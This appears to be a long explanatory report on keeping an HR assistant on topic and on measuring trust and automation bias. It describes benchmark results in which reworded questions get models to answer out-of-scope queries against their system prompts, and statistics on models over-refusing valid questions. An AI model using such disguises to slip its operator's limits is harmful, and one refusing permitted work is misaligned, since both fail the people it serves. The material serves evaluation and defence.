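| Mistral (24B) | 79.96 | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 |
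| Qwen-3 (235B) | 77.77 | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 73.33 | 99.32 | 80.42 | 35.82 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 53.93 | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 23.84 | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 |

The last five are open-weight models, which an organisation can download and run itself. The figure in brackets is the number of weights in billions. These models did much worse than Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly on the reworded questions. The cheaper closed models, which a team is likely to pick for a busy help desk, also did badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused nearly all the reworded questions, while the smaller Gemini Flash-Lite refused little more than a third.

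Models with similar scores can also differ widely in how often they reject valid questions. Mistral and Flash-Lite both score about 80, but Mistral rejects more than a quarter of valid questions, while Flash-Lite rejects about one in thirty. Flash-Lite would be the better choice for an HR assistant.

Even a score of 97 doesn't guarantee that a topic guard will hold. Lei and colleagues reworked a coding question further and got both ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus to answer it, although the system prompt ruled it out. But getting past the rules may not help the user much. In the banking role, Llama 3.3 answered 83.5% of the original exam questions correctly but only 71.3% of the reworded ones.

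The researchers repeated the test in Chinese and Hindi. All 12 models in the comparison refused more reworded questions in Hindi than in English, and the refusal rate for Qwen-3 (235B) rose from 28.70% to 61.57%. Translation may have made some of the disguised questions easier to recognize. Mistral, however, accepted only 48.95% of in-scope questions in Hindi. An employer with multilingual staff therefore needs to test each language separately. The published Chinese and Hindi scores for the Gemma and Phi models are unreliable because several don't follow from the formula. For Gemma-3 (27B) in Chinese, the published rates give a score of about 45, but the paper prints 22.26.

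Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. Lei and colleagues tested Qwen-3 models of seven sizes with and without it, and at five sizes it made performance much worse. The model with 32 billion weights refused 96.52% of plain out-of-scope questions without reasoning and 37.91% with it. The researchers suspect that long reasoning can lead a model to find grounds for accepting a question it should refuse. At the other two sizes, reasoning helped a great deal. It raised the overall score of the model with 30 billion weights from 65.10 to 88.64, the highest for any open-weight model without added remedies. At those two sizes, the reasoning version was a separately released model, while at the other five the researchers turned reasoning on or off in the same model. How a developer trained the reasoning version may therefore matter more than whether the model reasons.

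### What weakens the rules

In another experiment, five open-weight models played the HR helper. Each conversation began with a reworded out-of-scope question that the model had already failed to refuse, and more questions followed. Llama 3.3 normally refused 99.60% of plain out-of-scope questions, but after answering the first question it refused only 52.99%. Its refusal rate for reworded questions fell from 68.92% to 2.79%. Mistral still refused nearly all plain questions, but its refusal rate for reworded ones fell from 92.92% to 29.17%.

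Presumably the earlier answer makes another such answer more likely because it is still in the conversation. That is another reason to keep blocked exchanges out of the history, though Lei and colleagues did not test this.

Refusal rates in the experiment also depended heavily on the assistant's role. Llama 3.3 refused 68.92% of reworded questions as an HR helper but 4.21% on average across all 21 assistants, so a benchmark average is a poor guide to how a particular product will behave.

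The wording of the system prompt also affects how often a model refuses out-of-scope questions. The researchers divided their prompts into eight parts and added them one at a time. Llama 3.3 refused 18.38% of plain out-of-scope questions with the first part alone, 32.55% with four parts, 73.45% with five and 84.64% with six. In the published prompts, the first four parts set out the role and the allowed and forbidden requests. The fifth tells the model to resist attempts to override its rules, and the sixth supplies the fallback reply. Adding sample replies and a summary lowered the rate to 70.69%.

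Because the parts always came in the same order, the experiment can't separate the effect of a part's content from the effect of its position. Still, the invented HR policy has no equivalent of the fifth part, and adding one takes a sentence or two. The team should then check that the model still accepts valid questions, since Mistral accepted 90.57% of them with one part of the prompt and 71.73% with all eight.

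### Restating the policy or the question

Lei and colleagues suspected that models follow the system prompt less closely because the user's question comes last. They tried adding a short instruction after the question. One version tells the model to set the question aside, return to the system prompt and decide whether to answer. The other tells it to reduce the question to its simplest form before deciding, which removes any disguise. The scores in English changed as follows.

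| Model | No addition | Restating the policy | Restating the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 53.9 | 95.0 | 77.3 |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 65.1 | 91.9 | 83.2 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 70.3 | 86.8 | 88.6 |
| Mistral (24B) | 80.0 | 88.7 | 84.6 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 63.8 | 51.2 | 57.5 |

Llama 3.3 still accepted 98.29% of valid questions when the policy was restated, so this repair has little downside for that model. The same instruction cut Gemma's acceptance from 73.71% to 37.14% and, in Hindi, Mistral's from 66.57% to 18.57%. GPT-5 gained about three points from either addition. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained nearly four from one and lost more than eight from the other, but the paper's table and text differ on which was which. A team has to test both additions, which can be done in an afternoon, because nothing in these results predicts which models will start refusing valid questions.

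Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, strengthen the system prompt's effect by adjusting the model's score for each possible next token. Their method computes each score twice, once with the developer's system prompt (s) and once with a generic one (g). The new score, s + α(s − g), exaggerates the difference between the two, and α sets by how much. If "Sorry" scores 2 under the developer's prompt and 1 under the generic one, α = 1 raises its score to 3.

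They ran a smaller version of OffTopicEval on five open-weight models. A team can raise α to make a model refuse more out-of-scope questions, but the model then accepts fewer valid ones. As α went from 0 to 1 to 2, Llama 3.1 (8B) refused 17.93%, 60.63% and 80.71% of plain out-of-scope questions, while its acceptance of valid ones fell from 98.89% to 72.54% and then 43.89%. The paper's text describes acceptance as stable or rising, but its table shows a fall for all five models.

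Further training can backfire too. When Lei and colleagues trained Qwen-3 (4B) on 2,000 examples of questions to answer and questions to refuse, its score fell from 50.92 to 8.89. In small trials, they raised scores by 3 to 17 points by adjusting a model's internal numbers as it runs. This method requires access to the weights and a separate search for good settings for each model and task.

### Newer models and separate guards

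All these models date from 2025 or earlier. In June 2026, the research group declare-lab still listed GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leading closed models on the benchmark's project page. There seem to be no public OffTopicEval results for 2026 flagships, but they probably handle plain exam questions well, since two 2025 models already scored above 97.

The closest recent evidence is about limits on a model's actions rather than its topics. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave eight models tasks with set limits and a goal that encouraged overstepping them. The models stayed within the limits in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 10 percentage points on capability and by 35.6 on keeping to the limits. But the most capable of the eight models varied widely in how well they kept to the limits, so a team can't assume that a more capable model will stay in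 scope.

Recent models also still refuse too many harmless prompts. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which tests for harmful content, found that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones that looked doubtful. The rank correlation was 0.836, where 1 means identical rankings. Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless prompts.

Independent tests of separate topic guards are hard to find. The vendor Guardrails AI compares products for restricting topics in its *AI Guardrails Index*, where its own product comes first. *Poly-Guard* (2025) is a broader comparison, but it covers safety policies for particular fields rather than topic restrictions. On one set of legal policies, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail wrongly flagged 15% of safe items and LlamaGuard 4 flagged 87.5%, while WildGuard flagged none. These false-alarm rates mean little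 without the share of violations each guard caught, because a guard that never flags anything would also have a rate of zero.

### Why most blocked questions may be valid

Benchmark designers choose how many out-of-scope questions to include. In a working product, nearly all messages are valid, which changes what counts as a good guard. In an invented example, the employer's assistant receives 10,000 messages, 2% of them off topic. The guard catches 95% of the off-topic messages (190) and wrongly blocks 3% of the legitimate ones (294).

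| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off topic | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Legitimate | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 484 | 9,516 | 10,000 |

Of the 484 blocked messages, 294 (61%) were legitimate, so most employees who see the fallback reply have asked something the assistant should have answered. On a test set split evenly between legitimate and off-topic messages, 97% of the same guard's blocks would be correct.

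Catching more off-topic messages would hardly help, since only ten get through. Cutting the false-block rate from 3% to 0.5% would leave 49 false blocks, and four out of five blocks would then be correct.

The rate of wrongly blocked messages also understates how many people are affected. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) recommend counting the sessions in which the defence blocks any legitimate message. If each session of the invented assistant has five messages and the errors are independent, a 3% rate per message affects 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, of sessions. They also found that defences in the system prompt can make answers worse without blocking anything, so they suggest checking whether replies become shorter when the defence is on.

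### What a missed message costs

Many missed messages do no harm, which weakens the case for accepting those false blocks. If the assistant tells an employee which planet is largest, the employer loses a fraction of a penny. An employee who wants an exam question answered can also ask a public chatbot without disguising the question.

Lei and colleagues reply that even a harmless answer matters. They argue that a model that can't follow an obvious rule is not fit to follow complicated ones, and that answering a forbidden question is a sign that other safeguards may fail too. The experiment on lapses partly supports this, since one forbidden answer made others much more likely, but it tested only further off-topic questions. To support the wider claim, the researchers would have to show, for example, that a model that answers a physics question also becomes more likely to reveal a colleague's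 salary. Their real-world example, the Air Canada case, doesn't fit well either, because that chatbot misinformed a customer about the airline's own fares, the subject it was there to cover.

Dong and colleagues offer a narrower explanation. Post-training rewards models for being helpful, so they struggle with any instruction not to help. On this view, a model that answers an exam question it was told to decline has one specific weakness and may follow its other rules perfectly well. This is more plausible than a general loss of control but only partly reassuring, because the scope rules that matter most to an employer also forbid helpful answers, such as recommending a pension fund to an employee who asks which one to pick.

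The objection is therefore right about poems and exam questions, since a team shouldn't block many legitimate questions just to keep those out. It is wrong about regulated advice and assistants that can change records. Pfister and colleagues also found that restricting what an application may do generally made it harder to attack, which is a security argument for a narrow scope.

### Choosing the threshold

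If a guard's score p were the true probability that a message is off topic, the best threshold could be calculated from the harm each kind of error does. Blocking is worthwhile when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F / (F + M), where M is the harm from letting an off-topic message through and F is the harm from blocking an on-topic one. If letting through a request for tax advice does four times as much harm as a false block, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. If letting through a request for a poem does a quarter as much harm as a false block, the threshold is 0.8.

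Guard scores are seldom true probabilities on live traffic, particularly if off-topic messages were common in the training data. It is safer to choose a tolerable rate of false blocks and set the threshold to match. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this using only valid questions. The team deploying the guard collects, say, 500 valid questions that were not used to build it, scores them all and sets the threshold to block only the highest-scoring 1%. The chance of blocking a future valid question is then at most 0.01 + 1/501, or about 1.2%. This guarantee requires future questions to resemble the 500, so the team should recalibrate with new questions when the employer introduces a new pension scheme.

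This limits false blocks but doesn't ensure that the guard catches anything. When the out-of-scope requests belonged to a different field, Li and colleagues could catch 95% of them without rejecting any valid requests. When the valid and out-of-scope requests were both about banking, catching 95% meant rejecting 18% of the valid ones. In the invented example, that would be about 1,780 false blocks. Their tests used an older model, Llama 2, but the difficulty of separating neighbouring subjects isn't specific to that model. It is better to use a separate guard only for clearly unrelated messages and leave close cases to a more careful check.

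*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) recommends that a related kind of detector pass uncertain cases to a more expensive model or a person instead of blocking them. If the employer sends the 484 blocked messages to a stronger model, and that model releases 90% of the legitimate ones and 5% of the off-topic ones (also invented figures), about 29 false blocks remain and 180 off-topic messages stay blocked. This takes 484 extra model calls rather than 10,000.

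A team should compare guards by their catch rates at its chosen limit on false alarms. F1 scores can mislead because they describe a single threshold. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), in which developers tested their own filter for harmful content, reports nearly equal F1 scores on requests for the filter (88.8%) and a DeepSeek model (88.5%). With false alarms limited to 5%, the filter caught 78.6% of harmful requests and the DeepSeek model caught 46.6%.

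Even when a guard wrongly blocks few prompts overall, those blocks can be concentrated in one subject. *TWGuard* (2026) examined 21 safe prompts that another guard, Qwen3Guard, had flagged in a Taiwanese test, and 18 of them concerned politics. An HR assistant's guard might similarly block questions about sick leave that mention a diagnosis. The team should therefore break down false blocks by subject and by language.

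After launch, false blocks are easy to find because someone can read all 484 blocked messages in a day. Missed messages are much harder to find because, in the invented example, a random sample of 500 passed messages would contain only about 0.5 missed messages on average. To estimate the catch rate, the team has to keep writing near misses by hand and run them through the guard each time the policy, threshold or model changes.

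## Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance: definitions and measures

A team can test a topic guard by running questions through it. Warnings and rules about which answers to confirm are harder to test because they work only if they change what people do with an answer. An employee may say she trusts the assistant but never use it, or use it daily without noticing which answers are wrong. A team therefore has to distinguish trust, use and the ability to spot wrong answers before it can measure any of them.

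### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers still use the definitions from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review covering autopilots, factory controllers and other automated systems. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the system's output. Trustworthiness is how capable the system actually is.

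Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. According to Lee and See, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and practical limits such as time and workload affect whether the person acts on that intention. Self-confidence also affects reliance, since an employee who trusts the assistant may still go by her own memory if she thinks she knows the rule. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the opposite case of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option.

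Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds trustworthiness and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. In the invented test described earlier, the assistant answered 99% of leave questions and 85% of pension questions correctly. An employee who expects 92% on any question is right about the average, but she trusts the assistant too much on pensions and too little on leave. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, because she trusts the assistant as a whole rather than subject by subject. If she expected 93% on leave and 91% on pensions, she would distinguish the subjects but with poor resolution, because her trust would differ by only 2 points while reliability differs by 14. Trust can also be specific in time. For example, it should drop in the week after a policy changes, while the library still holds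 the old article.

They advise designers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." They also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better than a stronger one that people can't understand. An assistant that only quoted the relevant sentence of the policy would answer fewer questions, but an employee could see for herself whether the sentence covered her case.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described two ways in which reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on it too much, with no malice implied, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers that could have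 helped them.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which are common when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the event is. A topic guard has the same fault if most of the questions it blocks are valid, and it may well drive staff away from the assistant. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without regard for the work this leaves to people. An example would be an employer that closed its HR desk and left one officer to approve every answer from the assistant.

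### Doubting, checking and using an answer

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision).

Skepticism, verification and reliance can each occur without the other two. An employee who finds a pension figure odd but puts off her decision without looking it up is skeptical, but neither verifies the answer nor relies on it. An HR officer who routinely compares every fiftieth answer with the policy, with no particular doubt and no decision to make, is only verifying. An employee who reads that five days of leave carry over and books a flight without doubting or checking the answer is only relying on it. Combinations are also common, as when an employee doubts a figure but still puts it on a form that is due at noon.

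An employee can doubt an answer because of its content, for example when two of its figures conflict, or because they know that the assistant is weak on the subject, such as pensions. Knowing the assistant's weak subjects matters more when a false answer is fluent, because the answer itself then gives no cause for doubt.

Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly every study measured reliance, while few measured skepticism directly. Researchers often inferred skepticism from a fall in reliance, which is risky. When employees use fewer answers after a team adds a warning, the warning has succeeded if they are checking answers and finding errors, but it may not have if they are simply avoiding the assistant.

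Chat logs don't solve this problem. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges with chatbots and sorted users' replies by whether they accepted an answer, asked for support or disputed it. They caution that these labels identify what users visibly did, not whether they privately trusted the answer or successfully verified it. An employee who opens the policy in another window and finds that the assistant was right may send the same next message as one who never checked.

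### The two-stage experiment

To measure how advice changes a person's answers, researchers need to know how that person would have answered without it. In a two-stage experiment, participants first answer alone, which provides this baseline, then see the advice and answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Schemmer and colleagues, for instance, asked participants to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer.

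In an invented example, an HR officer does the same with 200 yes-or-no pension questions. Alone, she answers 130 correctly. The assistant answers 170 correctly, including 60 of the 70 she missed, but gets 20 wrong that she had right. She adopts 45 of the 60 right corrections and keeps 8 of the 20 correct answers that the assistant contradicts. She never changes an answer when the assistant agrees with her.

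| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 110 | Agreement |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 45 | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 15 | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Agreement |

Schemmer and colleagues calculate two rates from the 80 decisions on which the person and the AI disagree.

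- Relative AI reliance = right advice adopted after a wrong first answer / all right advice given after a wrong first answer = 45 / 60 = 75%.
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice = 8 / 20 = 40%.

Both would ideally be 100%, but the researchers don't expect anyone to achieve that, because some errors give no clue that they are wrong. They leave out the 120 agreements because a matching answer doesn't show whether the officer relied on the assistant or on herself.

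An older method counts all 200 decisions, including the 110 on which she received right advice but needed no help. Including those 110 is the only reason her rate of following right advice rises from 75% to 91%, or 155 of 170 cases. She also follows wrong advice in 22 of 30 cases. She had made the same mistake on her own in 10 of those 22, so the assistant misled her only in the other 12.

Studies also define these terms differently. Raees and Papangelis compare three schemes, under which the officer's 45 adopted corrections would count as "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance". When a question has more than two possible answers, a person can also switch from one wrong answer to another. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used law-school admission questions with five options and counted such switches as over-reliance, whereas the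 formulas above ignore them. Comparing two over-reliance rates therefore requires checking which decisions each one includes.

The two-stage design also has limits. Bo and colleagues chose it partly because people who see the question and the advice together have less reason to think for themselves, which can inflate over-reliance. But many employees ask the assistant because they have no answer of their own, so a two-stage test probably understates how often they would accept wrong advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or paid online participants, few of whom had much at stake.

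### Advice in the form of a number

When the answer is an estimate, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure how far with the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A manager expects 40 staff to request leave in August, sees a forecast of 60 and plans for 50. The weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. Ignoring the forecast would give 0 and adopting it fully would give 1.

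The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. Bo and colleagues asked people to estimate the number of beans in a jar. One person raised their estimate from 600 to 4,480 after receiving advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. The researchers dropped values above 5 or below −5 and treated advice within about 10% of the first estimate as agreement.

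They also had to decide how large a move counts as reliance. People relied on the advice in 79.7% of trials if any weight above 0.01 counts, in 60.7% with a threshold of 0.5, and in 32.7% with a threshold of 0.99. A claim such as "people relied on the AI in 80% of cases" therefore means little without the threshold.

The weight also doesn't show whether it was wise to move towards the advice. One jar held 856 jellybeans, so someone who first guessed 300 and then saw advice of 600 would improve their estimate by moving towards it, even though the advice is far off. Bo and colleagues therefore count a move as over-reliance only if it fails to improve the estimate. The weight is poorly suited to exact figures. An employee who remembers a pension contribution of £3,200, reads £1,920 in the advice and settles on £2,560 has a weight of 0.5, but their answer is wrong whichever of the two figures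 is correct.

### Why accuracy and stated trust are not enough

With the assistant's help, the HR officer's score rose from 130 to 163 right answers out of 200, or from 65% to 81.5%. This overall gain does not show how often she wrongly deferred to the assistant. In 12 of the 20 cases where it contradicted her right answer, she switched to its wrong one.

A second officer who also starts with 130 right answers might keep all 20 of the contradicted ones but adopt only 33 of the 60 corrections, and so also finish with 163. A stern warning might help the first officer, who needs to recognise wrong advice, but harm the second, who needs a reason to accept right advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report both rates for this reason in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Among 46 physicians whose average accuracy had risen, AI reliance was 64.3%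 and self-reliance was 64.6%.

Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter test, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person with the AI does better than either alone. The first officer fails this test because she scored below the 85% she would have got by always following the assistant. She would have got 190 answers right, or 95%, if she had chosen correctly whenever at least one of them was right. She fell 27 short of that because she ignored correct advice 15 times and gave up her own correct answer 12 times.

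Bo and colleagues combine the two rates into one number by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, which for the officer is 75% / 60% = 1.25. A value of 1 would mean that she follows both equally often, so 1.25 shows only a slight ability to tell them apart. The ratio is useful for measuring this ability, but a person who followed 2% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice would score 2 while hardly using the assistant.

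An overall score for appropriate reliance can also rise when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. If most advice is right, they can raise their score just by following more of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but finds no evidence that they helped people make this distinction.

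Self-reported trust is an even less direct measure of what a team needs to know. Researchers usually ask people to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's reported reliance and how often they followed the advice was 0.425, so differences in their answers accounted for about 18% of the variance in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would only predict how often people follow advice, not whether they follow the right advice, so both officers could give the assistant five out of seven.

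### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state the usual ideal that people should follow advice if and only if it is correct. By that standard, each of the officer's 12 changes from a right answer to a wrong one was a mistake. These changes were not necessarily irrational, because she could not see the correct answers when she decided.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two ways of judging the officer's reliance on the assistant. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the advice turned out to be correct. Strategy-graded reliance depends on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. On the 80 questions where they disagreed, the assistant was right 60 times and the officer 20 times. If she knew this and couldn't tell the good advice from the bad, she should have followed it every time, which would have corrected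 60 answers and introduced 20 errors. She changed 57 answers, of which 45 (79%) ended up correct, and kept 23, of which 8 (35%) were correct. She therefore made more errors by keeping her answers (15) than by changing them (12).

So following wrong advice can be rational. Lee and See similarly wrote that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong.

This defence holds only if the officer has no way to tell that the advice is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no pattern, from systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise. Suppose 30 of the 80 disagreements concern part-time staff, for whom the library still holds an outdated article. The assistant is right on 12 of those 30 and on 48 of the other 50. An officer who keeps her own answer on part-time staff and follows the assistant otherwise is right on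 18 + 48 = 66 of the disagreements. Adding the 110 answers that both get right brings her total to 176, or 88%, which is better than either she or the assistant does alone. She still follows wrong advice twice, but nobody could reasonably blame her for that. If someone had told her about the outdated article, following the assistant on part-time staff would be careless.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker facing the same task. It separates the loss from following advice at the wrong rate from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. A rough version for the first officer assumes that the ideal decision-maker can spot every error. She followed advice 57 times out of 80, close to the ideal 60. If the advice had been right all 57 times, she would have lost 3 answers instead of 27. The other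 24 losses came from misjudging which advice to follow, so urging her to trust the assistant more or less in general would not address most of the problem. If some errors give no clue, a fair benchmark would be lower and part of the 24 would not be her fault.

Whether the officer should follow the assistant's advice also depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, as does the best threshold for a topic guard. Suppose the assistant says that an employee is entitled to a higher contribution and the officer disagrees. If wrongly saying yes does four times as much harm as wrongly saying no, then by the same calculation she should follow the advice only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. At 75%, she should still say no, even though the assistant is three times as likely to be right as she is.

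The officer could also look the rule up. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person for whom gathering information takes effort, and shows that advice can make final decisions worse even when the person responds rationally. For example, suppose looking up the rule always gives the right answer, but the officer considers the effort as bad as 0.3 of an error. If she is 50% sure of her answer, she expects 0.5 of an error without checking, so she looks it up. If advice makes her 75% sure, she expects only 0.25 of an error, so she doesn't. Her expected loss, counting both effort and errors, falls from 0.3 to 0.25, but her accuracy on such questions falls from 100% to 75%.

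The paper therefore recommends recording how advice changes people's search for information as well as their final choices. For the HR assistant, the team could log how often officers open the policy before and after they start using the assistant. A drop might be a problem for the employer even though it would not prove that officers were careless. An officer who skips the look-up saves herself time, but a wrong answer mostly harms the employee, so the employer may have good reason to require a check that the officer could reasonably skip.

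## Automation bias: the evidence that people follow wrong advice

An HR officer who stops looking up rules because the assistant is usually right may be sensibly accepting some risk of error to save effort. Automation bias is a less sensible version of this behaviour, in which people accept automated output without adequate checking. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s in research on aviation. Many newer experiments are about medicine, where researchers can usually tell which answer was right.

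### Errors of commission and omission

An error of commission is acting on a system's wrong output, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a display wrongly reports a fire. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no warning, as when a pilot overlooks a real engine fire because no alarm sounds.

An officer who confirms a contribution of £3,200 because the employer's assistant gave that figure makes an error of commission. If the assistant explains how to extend parental leave but leaves out the deadline for the form, and the officer doesn't think of it either, she makes an error of omission. Experiments with language models tend to measure commission because it is easier to insert a wrong figure than to test the effect of a missing sentence. Medical imaging offers some evidence on omission. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez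 (2026) reports that image readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

### Complacency, anchoring and reasonable deference

Complacency is a lapse in monitoring, and it can go unnoticed for as long as the system works. An officer who no longer opens the policy after three months of correct answers has become complacent, even if the next hundred answers are correct too. Automation bias shows in the decision itself, when she passes on a wrong answer. Parasuraman and Manzey connected the two in a 2010 review, because people scrutinise an aid less as they trust it more.

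Anchoring is the tendency for the first piece of information people receive to influence their later judgements, even when it is irrelevant. It can occur without automation and often moves people's judgements only part of the way towards that information. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested for it in 28 trained pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, while seeing an AI's estimate. The AI's figure influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first figure. The researchers interpret this as confirming anchoring, but they also note that moving halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is generally rational, and such averaging would also give the two figures nearly equal weight.

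Some deference to wrong advice is reasonable. An officer who can't tell good advice from bad may be right to follow an assistant that is more accurate than she is. To call her biased, a researcher would have to show that she ignored a clue or skipped a check that was worth the effort. Most experiments measure only how many wrong answers people adopt, so their figures include both bias and deference that was reasonable at the time.

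### How often people give up a right answer

A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues proposed a narrower measure that counts only the cases in which someone was right, saw wrong advice and switched to it. Rosbach and colleagues used this measure and found a rate of about 7% among pathologists, close to the 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues had found across several medical fields. The pathologists still did better overall with the AI than without it.

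How small these percentages look depends on what the researchers divide by. In the invented example from the HR desk, the officer gave up a right answer 12 times, which is 6% of her 200 decisions but 60% of the 20 times the assistant contradicted her when she was right. If a tool is rarely wrong, the rate per decision will be low even if users accept every error.

Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which faulty decision support made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so if clinicians working alone got 20 cases in 100 wrong, they would get about 25 wrong with faulty support.

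### Doctors and students who receive wrong advice

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues reported a far larger effect in an experiment that Sánchez reviews. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, though the researchers had simulated the system. The suggested rating was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms, and the radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on whether it was correct.

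| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms. We can't tell from this comparison how many of those 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misread without suggestions, so the wrong suggestions may not have caused all the errors. The differences between the three experience groups are also based on only 27 radiologists in total.

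Training doctors in AI does not necessarily stop them from following its wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. One group was offered suggestions without errors, while the other was offered suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, about 70% of each group consulted the suggestions.

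Doctors given sound suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the gap on the flawed cases was about twice the average gap. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't establish whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. It also doesn't measure the effect of the training, because every doctor received it. Still, the result suggests that a course on the weaknesses of language models isn't enough protection.

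Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 medical students 25 multiple-choice cases from the American medical licensing examination. They divided the students into three groups of 37. One group had no help, one received correct AI explanations and one received plausible but misleading explanations. The misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly improve it. In an editorial on the trial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) add that students with misleading explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong.

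According to the medical news site EndoAI (2026), the researchers concluded that the harm from false explanations was more robust than the benefit from correct ones. But with 37 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The lack of a detected benefit also suggests that students did not simply adopt whatever the AI told them, since correct explanations should then have raised their scores a great deal. Perhaps the misleading explanations confused students who were already unsure, which would be a different problem from blind trust. The students had also not yet begun clinical work, and they answered exam questions without a supervisor or anyone else to ask.

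### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

In many jobs, the best response to a hard question is to admit you don't know and pass the question on. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI answer is available. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. Some participants could also get an answer from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

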